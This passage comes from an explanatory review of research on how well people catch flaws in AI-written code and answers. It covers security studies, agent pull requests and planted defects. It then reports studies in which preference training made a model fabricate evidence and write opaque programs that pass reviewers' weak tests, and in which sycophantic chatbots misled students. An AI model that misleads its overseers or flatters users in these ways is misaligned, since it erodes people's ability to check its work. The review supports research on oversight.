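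The students did not filter the suggestions well. Of the bugs in the assisted group's code, 36% came from the assistant, which had also supplied about a third of the lines, so its code was roughly as buggy as the students' own. One bug made the program keep using a piece of memory that another part of the program might already have released. For 17 of the 24 assisted students whose code had this bug, it first appeared in a suggestion. One of those 17 received 69 suggestions containing it and accepted five.

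The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain their different results. In Sandoval and colleagues' C assignment, even students without help made about two severe bugs per function, so an assistant had less room to make things worse. Perry and colleagues' Python tasks depended more on specific knowledge, such as what ".." does. People could find this with a web search, but a ready-made answer made them less likely to look. The assistant in that experiment could also write an entire solution, while Sandoval and colleagues' students wrote 60% of their lines themselves. The assistant did no clear harm in Perry and colleagues' C task, which suggests that the language or the kind of task mattered. But no experiment varied these factors one at a time.

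Both samples were small and consisted mostly of students. The confidence interval from Perry and colleagues' regression just includes no effect, so the two studies' results conflict less sharply than their conclusions do.

### Writing with an assistant and reviewing its code

Perry and colleagues measured how secure the finished code was, not how often participants missed flaws in the AI's suggestions. Each assisted participant saw different suggestions, some of them sound, and some participants wrote the flaw themselves. To measure a miss rate, the researchers would have had to show everyone the same flawed code.

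Their results also do not show how much of the problem was overreliance. Many of the unassisted participants did not know how to write a safe folder check, so they probably could not have recognised an unsafe one from an assistant either. The unassisted group had only 14 members, so each person changed its results by seven percentage points. Professional developers who know more about security, and whose jobs depend on the code, might check more carefully. But the participants knew that the tasks concerned security, and people at work often have no such reminder. In Braz and colleagues' experiment, simply reminding reviewers about security helped them find flaws.

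*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by Oh and colleagues that comes closer to testing people with planted flaws. Thirty professionals wrote code in a lab, and those whose assistant had been poisoned to suggest insecure code wrote insecure code more often.

### Newer assistants

The Codex models in these experiments are long out of date. In later experiments with better models, the assistant did not make security worse on average, but most of the code was still insecure.

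Jost and colleagues asked 159 freelance developers to build a small website with user accounts, using no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini or the paid version. They gave each working solution one point for each of five common weaknesses it avoided. The average scores were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with the free version and 2.26 with the paid one, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

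The assistants seemed to help most with well-known problems. Without AI, 40% of developers stored passwords insecurely, compared with 17% and 20% in the two Gemini groups. But in all three groups, more than 90% of the websites allowed cross-site request forgery, in which another website can act as a logged-in user. Developers with more years of programming wrote safer code, but those who reported security experience did not.

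Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, had 44 professional developers complete two Java tasks, one with GitHub Copilot running GPT-4o and one without AI. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server, and the other was to get a user's permission to read their Gmail account. On the harder task, 20 of 22 developers got their code working with Copilot, compared with 10 of 22 without it. The developers knew that the researchers would judge security, but none of the solutions were fully secure, with or without Copilot. In the connection task, all 44 left out the check that the server's certificate belongs to the server they meant to reach, so an attacker could pose as that server. Only four disagreed with the statement that they had solved this task securely.

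Only two developers deliberately mentioned security in their requests. The researchers then added a request to the saved conversations, asking Copilot to improve the code "based on security best practices". Copilot replaced an outdated encryption standard in 13 of 14 cases and added the missing certificate check in 42%. It did not fix or mention several weaknesses in the Gmail task. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of 15 professional engineers, likewise found that assistants produce plausible but incomplete protection unless someone asks for more. Asking for better security helps, but a developer who does not know that a check is missing cannot tell whether the assistant has added it.

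### Whether reviewers stop insecure pull requests

At work, code often goes through a second person before anyone uses it. On GitHub, a site for developing software together, a programmer proposes a change in a pull request, and someone responsible for the project merges or closes it. Coding agents now submit pull requests too.

Fu and colleagues, as cited by Mousavi and colleagues, found security weaknesses in about 30% of the code snippets that people had generated with Copilot and two similar tools and put into GitHub projects. This does not mean that people would have written safer code themselves. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports that 0.9% of agents' pull requests contained passwords or keys written directly into the code, compared with 2.2% of people's.

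Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, offer a rough test of the reviewers. They collected 675 security-related pull requests that agents had submitted to fairly popular projects up to August 2025, and ran an automatic scanner on the code before and after each change. In 104 cases, the change introduced at least one weakness that the scanner flagged. Their percentages for each agent and outcome give these counts:

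| | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weakness flagged | 51 | 29 | 24 |
| Nothing flagged | 303 | 190 | 78 |

Excluding pull requests that were still open, projects merged 64% of those the scanner flagged and 61% of the others. If the scanner was right in every case, the reviewers' d', a measure of how well they told flawed code from sound code, would be about zero, no better than chance.

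Scanners raise false alarms and miss real flaws, though, and more than a third of the warnings concerned slow search patterns, which a reviewer might tolerate. Projects also turn down pull requests for reasons unrelated to security, such as missing tests or a lack of follow-up. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,293 security-related pull requests from the same collection, rejection was more closely related to how complex and wordy the pull request was than to whether it mentioned security topics. Reviewers took longer over security-related pull requests than over others and merged a smaller share of them, so they were cautious about the subject, but Rabbi and colleagues' counts give no sign that this caution was aimed at the flawed ones.

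The 51 merged pull requests with flagged weaknesses probably include some that a person read and approved and others that nobody read. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies in which many agent-written pull requests received no human review, and in which people often guided the agent instead of inspecting its code independently. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, the share of pull requests with review records ranged from 5% for OpenAI's Codex to 51% for Copilot.

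## Programmers checking a coding agent's work for defects the tests do not catch

Unlike Perry and colleagues, Dissanayake and colleagues chose their coding agent's output in advance, so everyone who received a particular faulty function got the same defect. They focused mainly on silent defects, which the available automatic checks do not reveal.

### Six tasks with known defects

All 36 participants knew at least basic Python; 6 rated themselves beginners, 23 intermediate and 7 advanced. Each had six tasks, and in each one the agent wrote a single function to fit a written brief. Its code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that passed the checks in two, and failed the checks in two. When the code failed, a comment also pointed out the problem. The order varied between participants.

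Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Their code had to pass the checks before they could move on, but they could not see what the checks tested. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

| What the function should do | Silent defect | Participants who fixed it |
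|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times in each room | Also merges classes that follow directly on one another | 1 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Leaves members out of every class after their first | 3 of 12 |
| Report each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading listed instead of the latest | 4 of 12 |
| Build a waiting list without duplicates | Keeps a member's first listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 |
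| Merge duplicate tags regardless of capital letters | Separates "HIIT" and "hiit" again in the last step | 6 of 12 |
| Add up each member's charges and refunds | Ignores refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 |

The defect that only one person fixed was a one-character error. The agent's code should have merged two classes only if one started before the other ended, but it also merged them if one started exactly when the other ended. A class from nine to ten and another from ten to eleven therefore became one class from nine to eleven.

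The share of participants who fixed the defect ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the defect, about as wide as the range Basili and Selby found between programs, so the overall rate of 39% would have been quite different with other defects. Dissanayake and colleagues had not noticed these differences when they piloted the tasks, which suggests that even people who plant defects find it hard to predict how many reviewers will miss them.

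### From a general check to the right test

On the billing task, the function had to add up approved charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges. The agent's code treated refunds like cancellations and left them out too. These are some tests a participant could have run, with invented amounts:

| Test | Correct total | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|
| A charge of 50 | 50 | 50 |
| A charge of 50 and a cancelled charge of 30 | 50 | 50 |
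| A charge of 50 and a refund of 50 | 0 | 50 |

Rerunning the example from the brief, or asking the agent to check its work, might not reveal the defect. Testing a cancelled charge is sensible, because the brief mentions cancellations, but the code handles those correctly. A test with a refund exposes the defect, but the participant still has to notice that 50 is the wrong answer, correct the code and rerun the test. Someone can also find the defect by reading the code closely.

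Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each of the 71 tasks with a silent defect. In the 43 tasks where the defect remained, checking stopped at these points:

| Where checking stopped | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the provided checks alone | 6 |
| The participant made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| The participant tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
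| A test exposed the defect, but the participant did not recognise it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

In two thirds of the misses, the participant never tested anything specific to the task. When a result exposed the defect, the participant fixed it in 26 of 35 cases. Participants made some check beyond what was required in 65 of the 71 tasks, but many of these checks could not have revealed the defect.

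Some participants had the agent do part of the checking. One copied in the instructions and asked it to handle unusual cases, and another asked it to write tests and then ran them. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that tests an AI system writes along with its code are not independent evidence, because the user must then check whether the tests reflect what they wanted. If the agent assumes that refunds don't count, it may well write a test that expects a total of 50, and its code will pass.

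Even tests that someone else wrote cover only what their author thought of. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) ran seven agent systems on security-related tasks and confirmed that in 170 of 1,030 runs the code passed the functional checks but was insecure. All seven systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model, so newer agents may fail less often.

### Experience, confidence and time

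Advanced programmers fixed 57.1% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and beginners 16.7%. Participants rated their own skill, and the exact rates are uncertain because only seven were advanced and only six were beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This is plausible because giving an agent work doesn't necessarily involve practice in finding its mistakes.

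Heavy use of AI might weaken the skills that checking requires. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new software library. Using AI left them with a poorer understanding of the library and made them worse at reading and debugging code.

Participants were about as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed it. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Less experienced programmers missed more defects but were not correspondingly less confident.

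Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was a little more useful. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other. Ten of them said they had been more thorough on the task where they fixed the defect, and only one said the opposite. But some people simply gave higher ratings than others, so comparing different people's ratings was little help in telling who had checked more.

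Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Part of the extra time probably came after they found the defect, because they then had to correct it and test the result, so the difference does not show that more time would have helped the others. Participants who fixed the defect also spent more of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), possibly because they were reading and thinking. Everyone wore smart glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded their heart rate, but neither device's data reliably predicted whether someone would fix the defect.

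### How long a warning lasts

Participants did two rounds of three tasks. In each round, one piece of code was correct, one was silently defective and one visibly failed. After the first round, the researchers showed participants how their three solutions had done. Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (27.8%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second.

Participants made additional checks in about 91% of the tasks in both rounds. The improvement came from better checks and better reading of the results. Participants recognised the defect in 19 tasks in the second round, compared with 11 in the first. One participant had expected to have all three right and, after learning that one was wrong, suspected a trap and checked more carefully from then on.

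Seeing the first-round results may have worked like the security reminder in Braz and colleagues' experiment. But participants also had more practice by the second round, and every group saw its results before that round, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Average confidence hardly changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

A visible failure might also make people more careful with the next piece of code. Overall, it made no difference, as participants fixed about 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure and 40% of those that came after it. (The counts that follow add up to 37% for the second figure.) The result depended on what came in between:

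| Order of tasks | Silent defects fixed |
|---|---|
| Visible failure, then silent defect | 12 of 24 |
| Visible failure, correct code, then silent defect | 1 of 11 |

Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure makes people more careful for a short time, until one success restores their trust. The evidence is thin. Only six people had a correct task between the failure and the silent defect, and for them the silent defect always came last in the round, when they may have been tired or eager to finish. The defects also differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after an adjustment for that (p = 0.02). The comparison seems to count only failures from the same round, which leaves out people who began the second round shortly after a failure in the first.

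If the effect is real, it matters most for agents that are usually right. Two-thirds of the pieces of code in this experiment were defective, so participants had frequent reasons to be careful. Someone whose agent fails visibly once a week would have far fewer.

### Code labelled as AI-written

Reviewers often know when AI wrote the code they are checking, and many say they check such code more carefully. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracking the eyes of 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations as each reviewed four short Python files. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. The same passage was labelled for some participants and not for others, so differences in how people looked at it must come from the label.

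Eye tracking showed that participants' gaze rested longer on labelled passages. The label added about 5 seconds to the time spent on a six-line passage that otherwise took about 15 seconds, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, to the time spent on a 25-line passage. It made almost no difference on very short passages.

Participants' eye jumps stayed the same length. Short jumps usually go with close reading and long ones with skimming, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that participants looked for longer but not more thoroughly. That is a fairly strict interpretation, because someone who reads a passage twice at the same pace has arguably been more thorough. The label may also have added work, because it included the request that had supposedly produced the code. Fourteen participants used the request, and some went back and forth between it and the code to check whether the code did what was asked.

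The researchers planted faults in all four files, but they did not score who found them, and told the participants so. The experiment therefore shows what people looked at but not which faults they found. Looking longer may help somewhat. Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier study by Chandrika and colleagues in which people who fixated longer on the faulty code found more of the bugs.

They also cite an experiment by Bertram and colleagues in which reviewers who believed a machine had written a change looked less at the code and more at its tests. The tests are the wrong place to look for defects they do not catch.

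In *An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026), 37 students reviewed six code changes that the researchers had labelled as urgent or not, and as written by a senior or a junior developer. The urgency label affected how long the students took and how highly they rated the code's quality, but not whether they accepted it. The results need some caution because none of the labels mentioned AI, and part of the methods section describes a different task with GitHub Copilot.

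### More code than reviewers can read

The participants in these experiments had only a few short pieces of code to check. In a company where everyone uses AI, the amount of code also becomes a problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year.

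By the end, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025, and the company had labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The median pull request had grown from 35 changed lines to 61. The number of pull requests across the company had tripled while the number of reviewers had grown only by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

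On average, a developer's pull requests changed about 12,500 lines a month, up from 5,200 before. At the 150 lines an hour that Fagan recommended for operating-system code, reading one colleague's monthly output would take about 83 hours, or half a working month. Most of this code was probably easier to read than an operating system, but nobody could have inspected all of it as carefully as Fagan recommended. Wang and colleagues suggest that changes are also long because agents write long code, since their solutions to a standard set of programming problems are consistently longer than the reference solutions.

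The company's reviewers kept up by doing less on each pull request:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

AI review tools took over part of the work and covered about 84% of pull requests by the end. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but came to approve about twice as many without comment. Reviewers may still read carefully before approving without comment, so these numbers do not directly measure how closely they read.

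Reviewers checked AI-authored code at least as closely as other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month, the AI-authored ones received about 9% more comments from people and took about 20% longer from first review to merge. This fits the extra looking time in Khojah and colleagues' experiment. Reviewers seem to have given all code less attention, AI-authored or not, because there was more of it.

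Studies of open-source projects differ on how much review AI-written code gets. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that four of the five agents studied drew more comments per pull request than people did, although projects merged the agents' pull requests faster. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged pull requests people had made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Bodkin and colleagues found more code and fewer human comments per line in leading open-source AI projects, with the lowest comment rates for automated accounts.

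Bodkin and colleagues want AI companies to let independent auditors ask the people responsible for selected changes to explain them without help from AI. If they could not, work on the change would stop until they could. Bodkin and colleagues expect the prospect of an audit to make people check more carefully, and cite experiments by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more carefully. An audit would show whether anyone understands a change, but someone who understands a change well can still miss a defect in it, as some of the advanced programmers probably did.

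### Why a flat revert rate is weak evidence

At the company He and colleagues studied, reviewers merged roughly the same share of pull requests as before, and the share later reverted (undone) fell slightly. If reviewers had let many more defects through, one might expect more reverts.

A steady merge rate shows very little, because reviewers who approve everything they are sent also have a high merge rate. Reverts are more informative, but they depend on three things: how much of the code is flawed, how often reviewers miss the flaws, and how often somebody later notices a merged flaw and reverts the change. With prevalence $p$, miss rate $m$, and $r$ for the share of merged flaws that lead to a revert,

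$$\text{share of changes reverted for a flaw} \approx p \times m \times r$$

If 10% of changes are flawed, reviewers miss 40% of those, and a quarter of the missed ones lead to a revert, then developers revert 1% of all changes. The revert rate is still 1% if reviewers miss 80% of flawed changes but the AI writes half as many of them as people did. It is also 1% if reviewers miss 80% and the AI writes as many flawed changes as people did, but developers revert only one in eight of the missed ones, perhaps because fewer developers know the code well enough to notice the flaws. Reviewers could therefore be missing a larger share of flaws even when the revert rate stays flat, because that rate is the product of all three.

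For silent defects, $r$ is likely to be small. If the faulty billing function had gone into use, it might have gone unnoticed until a customer asked about a missing refund. By then, a developer would probably write a fix instead of undoing the change, and a fix does not count as a revert. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew by a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for pull requests overall. He and his colleagues could not tell whether these fixes repaired new AI-written code or old code. AI tools also write clearer titles, which made fixes easier to count.

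The researchers also looked at whether developers had to repair their own AI-authored code soon after merging it. Within a week, the same developer opened a bug fix in the same repository 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-authored pull requests than after others. But developers also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often, so they seem to have been busier in general. This check leaves out fixes by other people and defects that took longer to surface.

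He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but they cannot rule out some harm to it. The company could find out how many flaws its reviewers miss by planting defects in some pull requests, or by having experts with plenty of time review a random sample of merged code.

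## Wrong answers that became more convincing after preference training

In the coding experiments, people checked the output of finished AI models. Developers also use people's judgments to train the models. If people tend to miss a certain kind of flaw, this training may favour outputs that contain it, and the miss rate could rise even though the reviewers are as careful as before.

### How preference training works

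Preference training makes a language model more likely to produce answers that people approve of. In its most common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually take these steps:

1. They train the model to imitate good example answers.
2. They ask people to compare pairs of answers to the same request and choose the better one.
3. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score.
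4. They let the first model write many new answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The scores usually follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores should each win half the time. If answer A scores 1 point higher than answer B, people should prefer A 73% of the time, and if it scores 2 points higher, 88% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model so that its predictions fit people's actual choices as closely as possible.

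Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three measures of an answer's quality:

- True correctness is what the developers want. Experts with unlimited time could establish it, but not for the many thousands of answers that training requires.
- Human approval is the verdict of individual people with limited time, who take shortcuts and overlook subtle errors.
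- The trained reward is the reward model's score. It is a cheap imitation of human approval, so it also imitates people's mistakes.

Training optimizes a model only for the reward. Suppose a model cannot work out the answer to a question and can present its wrong guess in two ways. Reviewers approve a bare guess 30% of the time and a guess with an invented quotation 60% of the time. A reward model that imitates these reviewers will score the guess with the quotation higher, and training will make invented quotations more common. The model will be no more accurate, but the rate at which reviewers miss its wrong answers will climb from 30% towards 60%. This can happen without anyone, including the model, aiming to mislead people.

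Reward hacking happens when training raises the reward without achieving what the reward stands for. The result is often easy to spot, such as a summary that scores well on an automatic measure but is barely readable. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether a model trained on an imitation of human approval could also fool real reviewers.

### The experiment on questions and programs

Wen and colleagues used two kinds of task. In the first, the model was given a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words). It chose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argued for its choice. Reviewers saw the passage, the question and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Most people would need about 15 minutes just to read the passage.

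In the second task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a difficult puzzle. Reviewers had ten minutes to judge the program and could run it on their own tests. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests that came with the puzzle, an average of 34 per puzzle.

For each task, the researchers took an open model with seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and trained it first by imitation and then with a reward. For the question-answering task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two AI models.

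Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they simulated a reviewer. In a pilot, people had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its puzzle. This reward correlated with the reviewers' later verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between reviewers. Whether a program was actually correct correlated less with the reviewers' verdicts (0.49).

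The 35 reviewers for the questions were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. The 10 for the programs were students with experience in Python. Correct verdicts earned them more money, and they did not know which model had written an output. These are the results before and after the training with a reward:

| | Questions, task-specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programs |
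|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs accepted, before | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, after | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Wrong verdicts on all outputs, before | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Wrong verdicts on all outputs, after | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

The miss rate rose by 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 percentage points. With the task-specific reward model, reviewers ended up missing more than half of the wrong answers, which is worse than chance.

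The share of all outputs that reviewers approved rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 points, while the share that were correct barely changed. Reviewers became worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones (in signal detection terms, their sensitivity fell), not just more lenient. If they had only become more lenient, they would have approved more of the correct programs too, which would have offset some of the new mistakes. But for programs, wrong verdicts rose by 14.4 points, almost exactly as much as approval, so practically all the additional approvals went to wrong programs. With the task-specific reward model, reviewers even approved fewer correct answers than before.

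The reviewers don't seem to have tried less hard after the model's preference training. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after it. On programs, they spent an average of 558 seconds after the training, compared with 540 before, and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. Lack of time could still explain why they missed errors, since they used most or all of the time allowed in both tasks.

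The rise was spread across most reviewers. The error rate increased for 71% of reviewers with the task-specific reward model, for 76% with the general one, and for nine of the ten who judged programs. With only ten people, the result for programs is barely significant (p = 0.049). The miss rates come from cases in which both versions of the model were wrong, probably about 100 for each comparison. If one person judged each output, a rise of 24 points would be uncertain by about 13 points in either direction.

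Wen and colleagues also screened the reviewers. They dropped 10 of the 45 people hired for the questions, mostly for low accuracy or for agreeing with whatever the model claimed, and 10 of the 20 hired for the programs, for cheating or carelessness. Unscreened reviewers would probably have accepted more wrong outputs.

### How the outputs misled people

Wen and colleagues read the reviewers' explanations to find out what had convinced them. When answering questions, the model made up evidence both before and after the training, but the evidence it made up before was often nonsensical or irrelevant. Asked about the effects of redirecting money to open-access journals, the trained model chose the wrong answer and supported it with quotations full of economic statistics, which the researchers classify as fabricated. A reviewer accepted the answer because of the statistics.

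Other arguments used real quotations selectively. Readers of a science-fiction story had to decide whether the Belphins, who govern the Earth, are robots or aliens. The trained model wrongly answered that they are aliens and quoted lines that seemed to fit, and a reviewer concluded that it had given the evidence needed. The quotations were in the passage, so looking them up would not have exposed the mistake.

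Before preference training, the model sometimes argued for one answer and then the other, and reviewers noticed the contradiction. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and contained subtler reasoning errors.

Some wrong programs passed every test the reviewers thought of. One passed all four of a reviewer's tests, and the reviewer was completely sure it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the tests that came with the puzzle. The reward had favoured programs that pass a couple of simple tests, which were also the kind reviewers wrote.

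The wrong programs written after the training were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. In one pair, the program from before the training passed 58.1% of the official tests, and its layout was clear enough for the reviewer to see that it left out a condition. The program from after the training passed 32.6%, but the reviewer could not follow it, so they wrote three tests and accepted it when it passed them.

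Finally, the trained model made fewer of the errors that reviewers look for first. One puzzle asked whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give change to everyone in a queue. Before preference training, the model's program looked up the two previous customers without checking that they existed, a classic mistake that the reviewer caught at once. After training, its program was also wrong, but it avoided this mistake and passed all five of the reviewer's tests.

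Wen and colleagues also tried a detection method based on a model's internal activity instead of its output. In an earlier study by other researchers, the method had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them when a certain trigger appeared. It did little better than guessing on the programs from Wen and colleagues' model.

### The story that the reward model never saw

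Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this work. When they ran the published code for the questions with the general reward model, they also found that reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter, always A or always B, in about 98% of cases. The imitation-stage model that Wen and colleagues had published already answered B 88.5% of the time.

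The code contains a possible explanation. It gave the reward model the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but not the story. Without the story, the reward model could not check whether an answer was correct or a quotation was real, so it could only reward arguments that sounded good.

The model that answered the questions did not receive enough of the story either. During training, the code cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used another AI model, GPT-4o, to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the questions. It classified 88.6% of those in the training set and 86.4% of those in the validation set as insufficient. To test GPT-4o itself, they had it answer the questions from the full stories, and it was right 95% and 92% of the time, respectively. So in most cases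 the model in training could only guess and make its guess sound plausible.

The critics then gave both models the full story, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered instead of afterwards. They also changed the reward model's instructions so that quotations were marked as genuine or not. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training (36% to 70% in an appendix), while in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. The reward rose along with accuracy, so the reward hacking had disappeared.

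To test how much the missing text mattered, the critics left it out again and kept their other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward hacking did not return. The missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little, but it cannot be the whole reason accuracy fell in the original. Something about the older model or the original instructions must have contributed. The critics write in their summary that the reward hacking was entirely due to the missing text, which their own test contradicts. Elsewhere they make the more defensible point that an effect is fragile if it disappears when the model or instructions change.

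Their definition of reward hacking also limits what this test can show, because they counted it only if the reward went up and accuracy went down. A model whose accuracy stayed at chance but which became better at defending its guesses would not count, although reviewers might well accept more of its wrong answers.

Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human study, so they do not know how often people would have accepted their improved model's wrong answers. They retested only one of the three settings, partly because each run took eight powerful graphics processors about three days. Their argument about the task-specific reward model rests on the fact that it was never given the story either.

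The critics' case is weaker for the programs. The experiment's code cut off the puzzle description in roughly a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have favoured dense code that is hard to read. But they did not test this, and they say they would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect.

### What Wen and colleagues answered

A longer version of the critique, on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who say the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They describe the study as a "model organism", meaning an AI model set up to show a particular problem so that researchers can study it. They consider the deception unintended because they did not reward it or train the model on examples of it, but they grant that intention is a matter of degree.

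They say they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate supervisors who have no time to check long texts, as in earlier experiments on supervising AI. They also point out that common training software shortens long texts, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may have to do the same.

The argument about limited time is partly persuasive, because few people who rate AI answers read several thousand words before each rating. But a reviewer with three minutes and the full passage can still look up a quotation, which the reward model could not do. Chandna and colleagues add that the judges in the earlier experiments had help, such as a tool that marked which quotations were genuine.

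The reply is also hard to reconcile with the original paper, which presents its method as standard and contrasts it with studies that build misleading models on purpose. Chandna and colleagues say that the paper never mentions the missing information. An appendix table does list the reward model's inputs without the passage, but it also omits the passage from the answering model's inputs, even though that model received part of it. Readers could hardly have worked out from the table what the reward model received.

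### Which findings survive

The dispute does not affect the miss rates measured before reward training. Reviewers accepted 30% to 47% of the wrong outputs from models trained only by imitation. They had passed a screening, earned more for correct verdicts and knew that their only job was to check the outputs.

People did accept more wrong outputs from the trained models, but it is unclear whether ordinary preference training would cause the same rise. On the questions, the training could reward little except persuasiveness, so it isn't surprising that the model became more persuasive. The evidence from the programs is stronger, although the reward there came from a simulated reviewer who ran two easy tests. The program result shows what can happen when developers reward a model for passing weak checks and then let people apply similar checks to its output.

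Wen and colleagues' own comparison supports this reading. They repeated the training with true correctness as the reward and tested the results on 160 of the questions and puzzles. Correctness improved, and the miss rate rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. So the quality of the reward matters a great deal, as both sides accept.

Preference training can reduce the number of errors that get past reviewers even if it makes wrong answers more convincing. In the critics' corrected setting, the share of wrong answers fell from 51% to 28%. If the miss rate had still risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, as it did in the original, reviewers would have accepted wrong answers in about 20% of all cases, down from 24%, even though they would have caught a much smaller share of the wrong answers.

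Neither team ran the experiment needed to settle this question. It would involve training a model with the full text and a sound reward model, then showing reviewers its wrong answers from before and after the training without saying which are which.

Chandna and colleagues think it is clear in theory that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has happened in products trained on user feedback. They distinguish user feedback from feedback by hired annotators, which Wen and colleagues meant to study. Users rate answers to their own questions and may well reward a model for telling them what they want to hear.

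### Flattery that users did not notice

Before either study, researchers had found that people approve flawed answers because of their style. Wen and colleagues cite 2023 work by Hosking and colleagues on assertive answers, Sharma and colleagues on sycophantic answers (those that agree with the user too readily), and Kabir and colleagues on long-winded answers. More recent experiments have tested similar effects without the disputed training setup.

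In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning tried to repair two faulty programs, each with four planted errors. They had 10 to 15 minutes for each program and could ask a chatbot for help. For one program, but not the other, the chatbot had instructions to agree with the student's ideas. Both versions of the chatbot used the same AI model and received the same information about the student's misconceptions.

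Students achieved on average 49.3% of the possible improvement in the program's performance with the less agreeable chatbot and 4.8% with the agreeable one, a result not statistically distinguishable from zero. With the agreeable chatbot, they also followed bad advice more often and corrected fewer of their misconceptions. Yet they rated the two chatbots equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they had noticed no difference.

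The agreeable chatbot flattered students and also gave them worse advice. An AI judge compared the two chatbots' answers to questions that contained a misconception, and rated the agreeable chatbot's answer more accurate in 23% of cases and the other's in 68%. The students were therefore failing to notice wrong advice that matched what they already believed.

The setup made this likely, because students had to write down their guesses before using the chatbot and the researchers encouraged them to ask about those guesses. In pilot tests, the two chatbots behaved much alike when people just asked what was wrong with the code. The agreeableness came from the researchers' instructions, so the experiment does not show that preference training causes it.

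A case from industry does suggest that it can. In April 2025, as Bo and colleagues recount, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model for many ChatGPT users, because it was too sycophantic. The company blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check. This fits the critics' point about user feedback, though nobody reported how many more errors users accepted as a result.

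### Arguments for wrong answers

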